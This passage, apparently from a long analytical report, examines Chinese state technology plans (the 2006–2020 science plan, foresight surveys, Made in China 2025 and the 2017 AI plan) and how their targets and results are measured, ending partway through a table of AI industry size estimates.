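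So neither the pressure to produce nor the lost warning is unique to planning. Central direction of a nuclear programme also did not make a disaster like Chernobyl inevitable. France's government ordered a rapid expansion in 1974, and by the end of 1986 the country had 47,170 megawatts of nuclear capacity, far more than the Soviet Union. But it relied mainly on pressurised-water reactors, which lacked the RBMK's dangerous response to steam.

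Unusually few people outside the Soviet system could force it to correct a fault. The designer, builder, operator and inspector all answered to the same government, which had also promised the electricity. No rival supplier could gain by exposing the RBMK's flaws, no customer could refuse to buy one, and no court or newspaper could demand the file on the Leningrad accident. In April 1986 the Chernobyl operators still did not know what had happened at Leningrad more than ten years earlier. China in 2011 shared much of this arrangement, but online publicity and foreign attention gave its leaders a reason to act quickly. American institutions failed to prevent Three Mile Island, but a presidential commission published an account of the Davis-Besse warning seven months after the accident.

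## China's science plan for 2006–2020 and its technology foresight surveys

The railway ministry that approved the Wenzhou signals was a holdover from command planning. By 2011 the Chinese government guided most other technology more loosely, through research grants, tax breaks and published goals. It had been moving toward this approach since the 1980s, and its science plan for 2006–2020 is the clearest example.

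### From orders to guidance

In March 1986 four veterans of China's weapons and satellite programmes wrote to Deng Xiaoping, the country's leader. They were worried about the American plan for a missile shield in space and about Eureka, a European research programme. They thought China might never catch up if it ignored these technologies. Deng agreed within days. The government set aside about 10 billion yuan over fifteen years for seven fields, including biotechnology, space, computing and automation, and called the programme "863" after the year and month of the letter.

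The 1956 plan organised research around tasks for state institutes. Under the 863 Programme, panels of scientists chose which proposals to fund, and the programme aimed only to keep up with the world's frontier in a few fields.

Twenty working groups began work on a much broader plan in 2003, and the State Council published it on 9 February 2006. According to Xinhua's *China maps out plan for science development* (2006), China was to become an innovative nation within fifteen years and a world power in science and technology by the middle of the century. *China's 15-year science and technology plan* (Cao, Suttmeier and Simon, 2006) describes a further ambition to leapfrog into leading positions in new science-based industries.

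The Chinese State Council's *国家中长期科学和技术发展规划纲要（2006━2020年）* calls its goals "directional and guiding" and asks ministries to write the policies to carry them out. Public money was to go mainly to work that the market neglects, such as basic research. The state would encourage companies to do much of the rest by offering tax deductions, cheap loans and a promise to be the first buyer of important new Chinese products.

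But command planning had not disappeared. *China's 15-year plan for scientific and technological development*, a critical assessment, says Beijing strongly believes that innovation can be "decreed" from above. The best evidence is the plan's list of sixteen large projects, which the state chose.

### Sixteen large projects and some blank headings

The projects included chips and basic software, chipmaking equipment, mobile networks, machine tools, nuclear power stations, new drugs, genetically modified crops, large aircraft, and crewed spaceflight and lunar exploration.

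The published plan announced 16 projects but named only 13, 68 priority topics but only 62, and 27 frontier technologies but only 22. The sections on national defence, laser technology, and air and space technology were blank apart from their headings. A careful reader could count the fourteen missing items and guess that most were military. Soviet plans seldom revealed that much. When the plan expired, its successor was late, and a paper from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, written after March 2021, described a new one as "not yet in sight".

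Chinese scientists were arguing about large projects while officials were drafting the plan. In November 2004 Rao Yi and Lu Bai, neuroscientists then working in the United States, and Tsou Chen-lu, a biochemist in Beijing, published an essay in a supplement to the journal Nature. They argued that when officials choose a few huge projects, personal connections tend to decide who gets the money. They wanted funding decisions to be based on scientific merit and control of research funds to be taken away from the science ministry. In September 2010 Rao, by then a dean at Peking University, and Shi Yigong, a dean at Tsinghua University, wrote in the journal Science that the guidelines for the largest grants were often so narrow that everyone could tell who was meant to win. As a result, they wrote, researchers gained more from cultivating officials than from doing good work.

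In the plan, the planners had defended large national projects by citing nuclear weapons, the first satellite, crewed spaceflight and hybrid rice as proof that China gains from concentrating its resources. They noted that the United States, Europe, Japan and South Korea also run such projects. Each project would need its own justification before it started, and officials could change it later. The planners also conceded some of the criticism, admitting that departments failed to coordinate and duplicated each other's research. They promised more open reviews, independent evaluation of the main programmes, and special attention to small projects on which reviewers disagree.

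This is a reasonable defence of having some large projects, but a weak answer to the complaint about connections, because the ministries still wrote the guidelines. In 2014 the State Council reorganised research funding, partly because officials distributed the money with too little transparency. It merged the 863 programme into a larger one but kept the large projects as a separate category. The State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016) still lists the 2006 plan among the documents it builds on.

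The results were better where the goal was specific and the state was the customer. One goal was a 65-megawatt experimental fast reactor that produced electricity, which engineers started in 2010 and connected to the grid in 2011. Another was a supercomputer capable of a quadrillion operations a second, and by late 2010 China had the world's fastest computer, which ran at more than twice that speed. China also did well in spaceflight and satellites. In chips, where private buyers could choose foreign products, its trade deficit more than doubled after 2005. The goals for new drugs were too broad to assess.

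Some goals became irrelevant. The drafters wanted better contraceptives to help keep the population below 1.5 billion. China easily stayed under that limit, but by 2021 the government was so worried about falling births that it allowed couples three children.

### The headline targets

| Target for 2020 | Starting point | Official result |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending of at least 2.5% of GDP | 1.3% | 2.4% in 2020 |
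| Technical progress responsible for at least 60% of growth | 40.9% in 2003 | 59.5% in 2019, over 60% in 2020 |
| Dependence on foreign technology of 30% or less | Over 50% | 31.2% in 2016, when the government dropped the measure |
| Top five for invention patents granted to its nationals | 13th in 2005* | 3rd in 2018* |
| Top five for citations of scientific papers | 13th | 2nd |

*Counting only inventions with patent filings in the United States, Europe and Japan.

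Research spending is the most reliable of these measures because China defines it roughly as other countries do. However, companies that can deduct research from their taxes have a reason to count ordinary expenses as research. China narrowly missed its 2020 target of 2.5 percent, which it reached in 2022. The interim target was 2 percent by 2010 (Wu 2006, *Spending on R&D gets boost*), and China missed that too, with a share between 1.7 and 1.8 percent.

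The near miss looks less like an achievement of the plan when compared with the earlier trend. Research spending was about 0.6 percent of GDP in 1995, 0.9 percent in 2000 and 1.3 percent in 2005. Extending the 1995–2005 trend in a straight line gives about 2.4 percent in 2020, and extending the 2000–2005 trend gives 2.5 percent. The planners' target was roughly in line with that trend. Continuing it was not automatic, though, because the economy was growing so fast that research spending had to rise about tenfold in money terms. Most of that money came from companies. The government's share of research spending fell from about 40 percent in 2000 to about 20 percent in 2019.

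The share of growth that comes from technical progress depends heavily on a formula. Statisticians cannot observe technical progress directly, so they measure the growth left over after allowing for extra capital and labour:

share = (output growth − a × capital growth − b × labour growth) ÷ output growth

Suppose that output grows by 10 percent a year, capital by 14 percent and labour by 1 percent, and that statisticians give capital a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. The growth not explained by capital and labour, which is counted as technical progress, is 3.8 percentage points, or 38 percent of the total. If output and capital later both grow by 6 percent and labour does not grow, the unexplained part is 3.6 points, or 60 percent of the total. The country would meet a 60 percent target although technical progress had slowed slightly. If statisticians gave capital a weight of 0.5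 instead, the later figure would be 50 percent and the country would miss the target.

Something similar may have happened in China. The World Bank and a Chinese government research centre estimated that productivity, which is the same kind of leftover, grew 3.5 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis but less than 1.6 percent a year from 2008 to 2017. The official share rose over the same years, so its rise is poor evidence that Chinese technology was improving faster.

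Dependence on foreign technology is an even weaker measure. It is usually calculated as spending on imported technology divided by the sum of that spending and domestic research spending. A country that spends 100 billion yuan on each is 50 percent dependent. If it raises its research spending to 250 billion and imports the same amount, its dependence falls to 29 percent. The government stopped using the measure in 2016 because it was misleading, just before China would probably have met the target. China's payments for foreign patents and other intellectual property rose from 6.6 billion dollars in 2006 to 37.8 billion in 2020, while its receipts rose from 0.2 billion to 8.5 billion, so the gap more than quadrupled.

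Patents and papers were the easiest numbers to inflate. Local governments paid for patent applications, and companies needed intellectual property to qualify for a lower tax rate. Universities paid researchers cash for papers in foreign journals. In 2020 the government told universities to stop paying researchers per paper, and in 2021 the patent office ordered an end to application subsidies.

Subsidies alone do not explain the improvement, however. An inventor who files in America, Europe and Japan has to pay three foreign offices, which deters most worthless applications, and the number of Chinese inventions filed in all three places rose from 524 in 2005 to 5,323 in 2018. Subsidies also raise citations less easily than the number of papers, although a country with very many scientists can get many citations from its own researchers. Both rankings measure totals, so they favour large countries.

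### Asking the experts

The planners also wanted forecasts of which technologies were worth backing. *Foresight for Policymaking* (Mu, 2017) lists seven national foresight exercises in China between 1992 and 2016. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Mu directs a research centre, ran two of them. The largest surveys, and a later one by the Chinese Academy of Engineering, used the Delphi method, which Soviet forecasters had borrowed from RAND.

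| Organiser and dates | Experts who answered | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry, 2002–05 | 929 | 483 |
| Academy of Sciences, 2003–05 | 975 | 409 |
| Science ministry, 2013–15 | about 31,000 | 2,087 |
| Academy of Engineering, from 2021 | 2,925 in the second round | 922 |

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用*, describe how the last of these worked. The organisers invited 7,025 experts, and about a third took part. For each technology, the experts answered twelve questions, including how well they knew it, how important it was, which country led, when it would arrive and what was holding it back. The organisers revised the list of technologies between the two rounds and gave more weight to answers from experts who knew a technology well. About 70 percent of those invited to the second round did not reply, and some participants had nominated themselves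 online, so the result probably over-represents enthusiasts. Agreement in a second round may also mean only that people moved towards the average.

The scoring methods affected which technologies ranked highest. *Technology Foresight surveys in China* (Tsujino and Yokoo 2006) explains that the Academy of Sciences rated each technology's value to the economy, quality of life and national security, squared the three scores, added them and took the square root. A technology with scores of 90, 10 and 10 gets 91 by this method, and one with 50 for all three gets 87. With a simple average, the second would rank higher, at 50 to the first's 37.

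Chinese experts in the ministry's early survey put China about five years behind the leaders in roughly 90 percent of technologies. Respondents to the Academy's early survey ranked the United States first in 367 of 409 technologies. According to Mu, assessors in the ministry's 2013–15 survey thought China led in 17 percent of technologies, was level with the leaders in 31 percent and trailed in 52 percent. They put its overall level at 68.4 percent of America's, a more precise figure than opinions can support.

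That survey began with more than 10,000 suggestions. The organisers cut these to 2,087, and Wenhui Bao (2016) reports that the experts returned 116,000 questionnaires about them. After several more rounds of cuts, the organisers chose 100 key technologies. Each had to be feasible within ten years and important to the economy or society, and China had to be capable of taking a leading role in it. The last condition makes the list partly a set of targets rather than a neutral forecast of world technology.

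### How accurate were they?

The Academy of Sciences chose technologies based on a vision of China in 2020 that it drew up in 2003. Some of the figures in that vision are easy to check.

| China in 2020 | Vision from 2003 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people living in cities | 64% | 63.9% |
| GDP per person | At least $3,000 | About $10,400 |
| Internet users per 100 people | 40 | 70 |
| Mobile phones per 100 people | 50 | About 113 |
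| Fixed telephone lines per 100 people | 50 | 13 |

The urbanization forecast was almost exactly right, probably because people move to cities at a fairly steady rate. The income forecast was much too low, even allowing for inflation and a stronger yuan. The forecasters also expected people to have as many fixed lines as mobile phones, but mobile phones largely replaced fixed lines.

Forecast dates for single technologies are harder to score. The Academy's experts expected fourth-generation mobile networks in 2015, and China licensed them in December 2013. They expected a processor capable of a trillion operations a second in 2017, and a Chinese one was running in 2016. They expected solar cells that turn half of the light they receive into electricity in 2022, but the best laboratory cells that year reached just under 48 percent. They also expected networks using IPv6, a newer system of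 internet addresses, in 2013. Chinese universities already had one in 2004, but hardly any ordinary users did until after 2017, so the forecast date was nine years too late or at least four years too early, depending on whether university networks count. Four examples are too few to calculate a success rate.

The ten years covered by the ministry's 2016 forecasts have now passed. Chen (2016), in *10年后，科技与你这样相遇*, reported that China would have a computer ten times as fast as its record-holder at the time, that people might get online through street lights, and that robots would be as common as the internet. In 2021, Chinese scientists were publishing work done on a computer of about that speed. People do not normally get online through street lights, and robots are common in Chinese factories but far less common than the internet. Chen also reported that information would travel at nearly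 the speed of light, but radio signals already did.

No official check of the accuracy of the ministry's or the Academy of Sciences' surveys seems to be public, and Zhou and colleagues write that China has rarely evaluated its foresight work. Before Zhou and colleagues' own survey, the Academy of Engineering asked experts to reconsider its previous list, which looked ahead to 2035. The experts judged that about 17 percent of the technologies no longer belonged on the list and about 20 percent needed changes. They were assessing whether the list was still relevant, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many of the forecasts had come true. Japan publishes such figures. For its first seven surveys, between 62 and 73 percent of the forecast technologies eventually arrived.

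The surveys may also have influenced policy less than their size suggests. The ministry intended its 2002–05 survey to inform the 2006 plan, and Li and Chen (2010), in *National technology roadmapping of China*, report that the country's first national technology roadmap used large Delphi surveys. But Mu says that before 2012 China had no systematic way of using foresight in policymaking. The surveys could show outsiders what Chinese scientists thought was important and how far behind they felt, but outsiders still had to check the budgets to see whether the government shared those priorities.

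## Made in China 2025

In May 2015, nine years into the science plan for 2006–2020, the State Council issued Made in China 2025, a separate ten-year plan for manufacturing. Outsiders have probably checked it more thoroughly than any other Chinese plan, because official advisers attached more than 250 specific targets to it, many with a number and a date. They still disagree about the results. One says China achieved more than 86 percent of the goals, and another thinks it broadly succeeded in only about half of the sectors.

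### Ten sectors and a Green Book

China was already the world's largest manufacturer in 2015, but the State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) called its industry "large but not strong". Chinese manufacturers relied on foreign countries for key technologies and advanced equipment, and they had few well-known brands. The plan covered the first ten years of an effort to make China the world leader in manufacturing by 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic.

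Made in China 2025 targeted ten sectors: information technology, including chips; machine tools and robots; aircraft and spacecraft; ships and offshore equipment; railway equipment; energy-saving and electric vehicles; electrical equipment; farm machinery; new materials; and medicines and medical devices.

Most of the numerical targets for particular technologies come from a companion volume, the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower's *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015), usually called the Green Book. The government had set up the committee under a vice-premier that August. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes the committee's methods in a staff report, *Made in China 2025* (2025). The committee drew on 48 academics and more than 400 industry experts and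 senior representatives, who generally started from forecasts of markets and technology. In fields where China was already strong, such as shipbuilding, the targets followed the existing trend. The committee probably raised other targets to suit political goals.

The industry ministry described the Green Book as a purely scientific document, and the government has said it is not binding. But a vice-premier, Ma Kai, endorsed it in public, and *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025) found that major banks cited plans like it as guidance for their lending. The Green Book is therefore a useful clue for forecasters to where money would go, even if its writers did not expect every target to be met.

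Some of the Green Book's market-share targets count goods that foreign companies make in China, and others do not. According to Boullenois and her colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group, foreign companies held roughly 80 percent of the Chinese market for CT scanners in 2022, but imports met only about 40 percent of demand. The domestic share was therefore about 60 percent if it includes scanners that foreign companies made in China, and about 20 percent if it does not.

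### What the Commission found

The Commission compared the main targets in the first Green Book with the latest results it could find. These are some of the best known:

| Technology | Target | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Half of domestic demand by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 | No |
| Electric vehicles | 80% of the domestic market by 2025 | About 91% in 2024 | Yes |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% of the domestic market by 2025 | About 33% | No |
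| Industrial robots | 70% of the domestic market by 2025 | 52% in 2024 | No |
| C919 airliner | Deliveries of a 150-seat jet by 2020 | First commercial flight in 2023 | No |
| Space station | Complete by 2020 | Completed in 2022 | No |

China completed its space station two years late. In machine tools it fell 47 percentage points short of its target, and Chinese firms hardly compete in the most advanced machines. Their share of that market was 8 percent in 2018 and 16 percent in 2022, while they made nearly all the simplest machines. Local governments first subsidised machine tools, then moved the money to robots, and some toolmakers went bankrupt.

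Chinese firms' measured progress toward the robot target depends on the estimate of their 2015 share. The Commission puts that share at 18 percent, so they made almost two-thirds of the planned gain. Boullenois and colleagues put it at 29 percent, which would mean they made a little over half. China met a separate target of having one or two of the world's top five robot makers, but only because the Chinese company Midea bought one of them, the German firm Kuka, in 2016.

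Outsiders could learn almost nothing from some of the targets. The Green Book set a target for Chinese firms to supply 80 percent of the domestic market for renewable and other new energy equipment by 2025, but they already supplied more than 95 percent of the wind turbines in 2015. In farm machinery, their share started at 90 percent, the target was 95, and the share was still 90 in 2023. The state-owned train maker CRRC was supposed to make 40 percent of its sales abroad but made about 16 percent. The Commission attributes this shortfall to success at home, where China was building so many high-speed lines that they absorbed the industry's effort.

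### Whose chips the figure counts

The Commission gives China's self-sufficiency in chips as 16.6 percent, a figure it took from a Chinese trade article. That figure probably includes a great many chips that foreign companies made.

The market research firm IC Insights (2021) estimated that chips made in China were worth 15.9 percent of the country's 143.4-billion-dollar chip market in 2020, up from 10.2 percent in 2010. This includes chips from every factory in China, whoever owns it. Companies with headquarters in China made only 8.3 billion dollars' worth, or 5.9 percent of the market, according to TechNode's *China made 6% of chips it used in 2020* (2021). In 2021 the two shares were about 16.7 and 6.6 percent. The owners of the other factories include Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, TSMC of Taiwan and the American firm Intel, according to Semiconductor Digest. The Commission's 16.6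 percent is so close to the broader figures that it almost certainly includes foreign-owned factories too.

The target is doubtful too. The advisory committee wrote that the output of Chinese-made chips was "expected" to meet 41 percent of domestic demand in 2015, 49 percent in 2020 and 75 percent in 2030. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that this is a forecast, but then treats it as a goal. The committee must also have counted something broader than IC Insights did, because its figure for 2015 was more than twice what IC Insights found five years later. The committee may have added the sales of companies that design or package chips to those of the factories.

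Comparing 50 percent with 16.6 percent therefore exaggerates the shortfall. The committee expected the share to grow by about a fifth between 2015 and 2020. If the IC Insights share rose steadily through the decade, it also grew by about a fifth in those five years. Checking the committee's forecast would require a 2020 figure calculated by its own method. The committee's forecast of demand was too high. It expected China to buy 43 percent of the world's chips in 2020, but the actual share was 34 percent, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025).

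TechInsights also estimated that factories in China would make $33.6 billion worth of chips in 2025, or 18.4 percent of a $183 billion market. Had the share kept growing as it did from 2010 to 2020, it would have reached about 18.8 percent. After the 2020 results came in, IC Insights forecast 19.4 percent for 2025, as eeNews Analog's *China will miss 2025 IC self-sufficiency goals* reported. Outsiders who extended the trend came close, and on this measure ten years of heavy spending did not raise China's share above it. The Commission expects about 30 percent for 2025, so it must be using yet another count.

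The 70 percent target for 2025 in Made in China 2025 applies to "core basic components and key basic materials" across manufacturing. A summary of the plan by a trade association, USITO's *State Council Releases 'China Manufacturing 2025' Plan*, gives aerospace, communications, railway equipment and home appliances as examples, with an interim goal of 40 percent by 2020. Boullenois and colleagues state that the plan had no explicit self-sufficiency target for chips. Journalists still often judge China's chip results against the 70 percent figure, as TechNode and eeNews Analog did. Even China Daily, a state newspaper, attributed the chip goal to the State Council in *Self-sufficiency rate of China's chip industry to reach 70%* (Chen, 2020). The mistake is understandable, since the components are vaguely defined and the Green Book does give 75 percent for chips in 2030.

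### Why the evaluators disagree

| Evaluator | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Compares the main targets with results, then judges each sector | Broadly met in about half the sectors |
| Boullenois and colleagues | Rate each sector on dependence, competitiveness and technology | Strong throughout in two sectors |
| South China Morning Post | Counts completed goals | More than 86% |

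The last of these verdicts comes from the South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025*, published in April 2024. The newspaper compiled more than 260 goals from official books and other sources and checked whether China had achieved each one. *Most targets of 'Made in China 2025' plan achieved*, a newsletter summary from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, gives the overall score. New materials scored lowest, at 75 percent.

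A count like this gives the same weight to making a product as to winning a market with it. The newspaper's reporters judged that China had met most of its goals in chips and other information technology because Chinese companies could now make products such as server processors and solid-state drives. The Commission looked at market shares for chips and chipmaking equipment and marked every target as missed. Both could easily be right. The reporters also counted the space station as achieved, while the Commission marked it as missed because it was late. The reporters described only some of the goals, so outsiders cannot check their total. The newspaper, which is owned by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, presented the result as proof that American tariffs and sanctions had failed.

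The Commission's tables show much weaker results than its headline. Of the 40 targets, it marks 14 as met, 19 as missed, 5 as mixed and 2 as unclear. Seven of the misses are in aviation. The Commission counts half of the sectors as successes, namely electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, medicines and medical devices, and space. But the planners grouped space with aviation in one sector, so counting it as a full success is generous. In medicine, China did well on new drugs but missed both localisation targets for medical devices.

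Boullenois and colleagues thought the original targets somewhat arbitrary, so they assessed China's progress towards the plan's purposes as well as its targets. They rated every sector as strong, mixed or weak on four questions: whether China still depends on imports, whether it depends on foreign companies (including those with factories in China), whether its firms are competitive abroad, and whether they are technological leaders. They used trade figures, market shares, company revenues, international patents, interviews and a survey of American companies. They rated railways and electrical equipment strong on all four questions.

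The electric car industry, China's clearest success, is part of a sector that they rated only mixed on every question. The sector also includes energy-saving petrol cars, and foreign firms still had about 60 percent of China's petrol car market in early 2024. In farm machinery, they gave China full marks for a localisation rate of about 90 percent, while the Commission called the same figure a mixed result. That rate matches the Green Book's 2020 target but falls short of its 2025 target.

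None of these methods can show how much the plan itself achieved. The two sectors that Boullenois and colleagues rated strong throughout had essentially reached self-sufficiency by 2015. They also found that government grants to listed companies grew at least as much outside the ten sectors as inside, although tax breaks followed the plan more closely. They cite a company-level study that found the plan had directed subsidies into research without raising productivity or profits much.

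The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026) is more favourable. It acknowledges that the transformation began before 2015 but links the plan's launch to a notable acceleration in growth. China's share of world manufacturing does not support this link, since it rose from 14 percent in 2008 to 26 percent in 2015 but only to about 29 percent in 2023. Part of that slowdown was probably unavoidable, because a country with a quarter of the world's output has less room to grow. Total share is also a poor measure of whether the goods became more advanced.

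### Electric vehicles

The Chinese government began promoting electric cars in 2007. It hoped to overtake American, German and Japanese carmakers with a new technology because they were far ahead in petrol engines. By 2015 it already had a policy and a small industry, and Made in China 2025 expanded both. That year electric vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, made up 3 percent of the Chinese car market. In August 2024 they made up 40 percent.

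The state helped both makers and buyers of electric vehicles. Makers received grants, cheap loans, and discounted land and electricity. Buyers received tax exemptions, rebates, and faster registration, which is valuable in cities that limit new cars. Local governments bought electric buses and taxis and paid for charging points. From 2015 to 2019, a car qualified for subsidies only if it had a Chinese-made battery, so the subsidies also helped build a battery industry. BYD, now the largest Chinese maker, sold 69,222 electric vehicles in 2015 and almost 4.3 million in 2024.

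The Green Book's target was 3 million sales of Chinese-brand electric vehicles, and the industry sold 3.5 million in 2021. The Commission had to calculate Chinese brands' 91 percent share of the domestic market indirectly. About 17 million electric vehicles were sold worldwide in 2024, and Chinese brands made up 62 percent of them, or some 10.5 million. Subtracting the roughly 562,000 sold abroad leaves about 10 million in China, where total sales were 11 million. Boullenois and colleagues report that Chinese firms had 17 percent of the market outside China, which would be about a million vehicles. That figure would lower the domestic share to about 87 percent, still well above the 80 percent target.

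The same paper puts Chinese companies' share of the domestic electric car market at 36 percent in 2020 and almost 52 percent in 2023. These figures are hard to reconcile with its conclusion that China fully achieved its target of 70 percent by 2020. They may describe the whole car market.

The Commission attributes China's uneven results across industries to four obstacles. China struggled where newcomers needed large investments and long experience, where a few foreign firms guarded the technology, where customers trusted established brands, and where progress depended on basic research. Electric cars had few of these obstacles. No foreign company dominated the market in 2015, and tariffs and subsidy rules limited sales of imported cars in China. Chinese firms could get much of the technology through joint ventures and acquisitions, such as the 2013 purchase of the American battery maker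 A123 Systems.

Despite this success, state support has led to so much excess capacity and such low prices that most Chinese makers of electric cars and batteries lose money. The Green Book's targets for sales and market share could not reflect these losses, because a car sold at a loss counts as much toward the targets as any other.

### Advanced chips

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a size in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced processes. The advisory committee wanted 16- and 14-nanometre chips in mass production by 2020. It later wanted Chinese companies to make half of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes. In 2023 they met 9.6 percent of domestic demand for that equipment. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has since made 7-nanometre chips with older machines, but at high cost and with many defects. The Commission reports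 that many analysts think China is at least two years behind the leaders.

Lack of money cannot explain this, since state-led investment in the industry had passed 150 billion dollars by 2024, about three times what the United States had set aside for its own chip factories. The harder problem was knowledge that the state could not buy. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it has about 90 percent of the market for the next-best kind. Foreign chipmakers built factories in China but made their most advanced logic chips, which carry out calculations, at home.

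China had acquired high-speed train technology by making foreign manufacturers share it in return for access to its huge market. It could not easily do this with chips. Its factories needed foreign chips for the phones and computers they exported, so officials were unwilling to threaten to block chip imports.

American export controls made it harder for China to catch up. The country-wide rules on advanced chips and chipmaking machines probably slowed it, but they date from October 2022, so they cannot explain why it fell short in 2020.

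China did much better with older types of chip, which go into cars, appliances and weapons. Its companies' share of the world's capacity to make logic chips of 28 nanometres or more rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023. The gains in memory chips went largely to foreign firms, as South Korean companies own about 62 percent of the production in China. Chinese producers supplied none of the country's memory chips in 2015 and 10 to 15 percent in 2022.

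The two American reports conflict on whether heavy upfront investment is an obstacle for China. The Commission lists it as one, but Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese firms grew fastest in industries that need a lot of capital, because the state could supply it. China's growth in shipbuilding and solar panels supports their finding. The shared obstacle in chips and airliners is probably that a company needs years of accumulated know-how, which money can only partly replace.

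The Commission's reasons fit the results partly because it worked them out afterwards. High-speed trains also had strong foreign incumbents, but China succeeded there because it was by far the biggest customer. Still, most of the obstacles in chips and aircraft were visible in 2015. A forecaster could have predicted the results better by looking at who held the technology, and whether China could make them share it, than by relying on the Green Book's percentages.

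### An airliner with many targets and drones with almost none

The state-owned company COMAC develops the C919, a jet about the size of a Boeing 737. In 2015, COMAC promised a first flight in 2016 and a first delivery in 2019. The jet first flew in 2017 and carried its first paying passengers in 2023. COMAC delivered 13 C919s in 2024, which met about 7 percent of domestic demand that year. The target for 2025 was 10 percent.

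The C919 is closer to a real success than most of China's aviation results, but it depends heavily on foreign parts. Its engines come from a French-American joint venture, and Boullenois and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found only 14 Chinese companies among its key suppliers, half of them joint ventures with foreign firms. The Chinese engine that was supposed to be on sale by 2025 had not yet flown on a C919 when the Commission reported in November 2025. COMAC has more than a thousand orders, but only those from Chinese-owned airlines are firm, and Europe's aviation regulator does not expect to certify the jet before 2028. These limits do not show that the programme has failed. According to one of the Commission's witnesses, COMAC is the only company in 80 years to join the small group that makes large airliners.

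The planners set only vague goals for drones, with no numerical targets. DJI, a Shenzhen company, now has almost 70 percent of the world drone market and more than 90 percent of the consumer market. It benefited from subsidies, state investors, and its control of almost the whole supply chain, from metals to assembly.

The Green Book does not explain the lack of numbers. The Commission suggests that Beijing saw no urgency, since DJI already had half of the North American market in 2015 and the military value of small drones was not yet obvious. If so, precise targets partly reflected where officials felt behind. Ranking technologies by how many numbers the Green Book gave them would have put helicopters and small aircraft, where China achieved very little, above drones. But this is only one case, and the planners did set numbers for shipbuilding, where China was also ahead.

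### The plan disappears from official speech

Foreign governments and companies saw the market-share targets as a threat. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce published a report criticising the plan. In 2018 a US government investigation found China's trade practices, including the plan, "unreasonable and discriminatory". That year the US government put tariffs on $50 billion worth of Chinese goods, choosing industries that the plan favoured. It also tightened controls on exports and Chinese investment.

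Chinese officials responded by talking about the plan less. They cut back press coverage and avoided the phrase "self-sufficiency rate", and by 2019 Made in China 2025 no longer appeared in policy lists or important speeches. Officials also removed many of the related documents from government websites, but too late to hide the targets, whereas Soviet planners had taken out sensitive material before publication. Archived copies survive, and researchers at Georgetown University translated the plan and part of the Green Book.

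China kept pursuing Made in China 2025, although some observers thought it had abandoned the plan. Annual state investment through government guidance funds, which buy stakes in favoured industries, grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Tax breaks for innovation grew by almost 29 percent a year from 2018 to 2022. Ministries continued the work under other slogans, such as "high-quality growth", and in 2020 China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for an "independent, controllable, safe, and reliable" domestic production system.

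The silence made China's intentions harder to follow. Boullenois and her colleagues complain that China has become more secretive about technology for national security reasons, which makes it harder to judge what Chinese firms can do. According to reports in May 2025, officials were preparing a successor to the plan, something like a "Made in China 2035", with chipmaking equipment among its priorities. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, thought Xi might prefer a less conspicuous plan this time.

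## China's 2017 AI development plan

Officials stopped mentioning Made in China 2025 within four years of its launch, but they kept citing the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. Foreigners probably quote the AI plan more than any other Chinese technology plan, usually for its goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. By the official count, China's AI industry passed the plan's 2030 size target in 2025. The plan's goals for the technology itself are vaguer, and China's record on them is more mixed.

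### Three steps to 2030

Besides its promises on law, ethics and safety, the plan has goals for three dates. All the sums are minimums, in yuan.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion | 1 trillion | Overall technology and applications "in step with globally advanced levels" |
| 2025 | 400 billion | 5 trillion | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level |
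| 2030 | 1 trillion | 10 trillion | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels; China the "primary AI innovation center" |

The State Council's capability goal for 2020 was much the same as one the government had already set for 2018. In 2016 the government issued a three-year "Internet Plus" plan for AI, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In it, the government promised that Chinese AI would be in step with the rest of the world by 2018, with a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan. The 2020 date may therefore not have been a careful forecast.

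In DigiChina's translation, the 2017 plan claims that China led the world in speech and image recognition and ranked second in scientific papers and patents. It also admits that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

### What counts as the AI industry

The State Council never defined the "core" AI industry. Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cited an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for 2017, so the industry apparently had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the target. Xinhua (2021) reported that it reached 303.1 billion yuan in 2020, twice the target, citing a figure from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

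The two numbers almost certainly describe different industries. CAICT reported growth of 15.1 percent for 2020, so its figure for 2019 must have been about 263 billion yuan. On that definition, China had met the 2020 target of 150 billion at least a year early. But the consultancy iiMedia Research's *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* put the core industry at just over 51 billion yuan in 2019, so it would have had to triple in a year to reach the target. iiMedia Research later reported 150 billion for 2020 and forecast 400 billion for 2025. These figures exactly match the State Council's targets, so the consultancy may have copied them.

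iResearch, another consultancy, made a narrower count that looks more like a measurement. Its *2024年中国人工智能产业研究报告* (2025) gives figures from 2022 onwards. The official figures in the table below come from CAICT. Its estimate for 2023 appears in Yan's *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (2024), and its later ones are in its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026). The industry minister gave the same total for 2025 in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

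| Billion yuan | Plan's minimum | CAICT | iResearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 | 303 | – |
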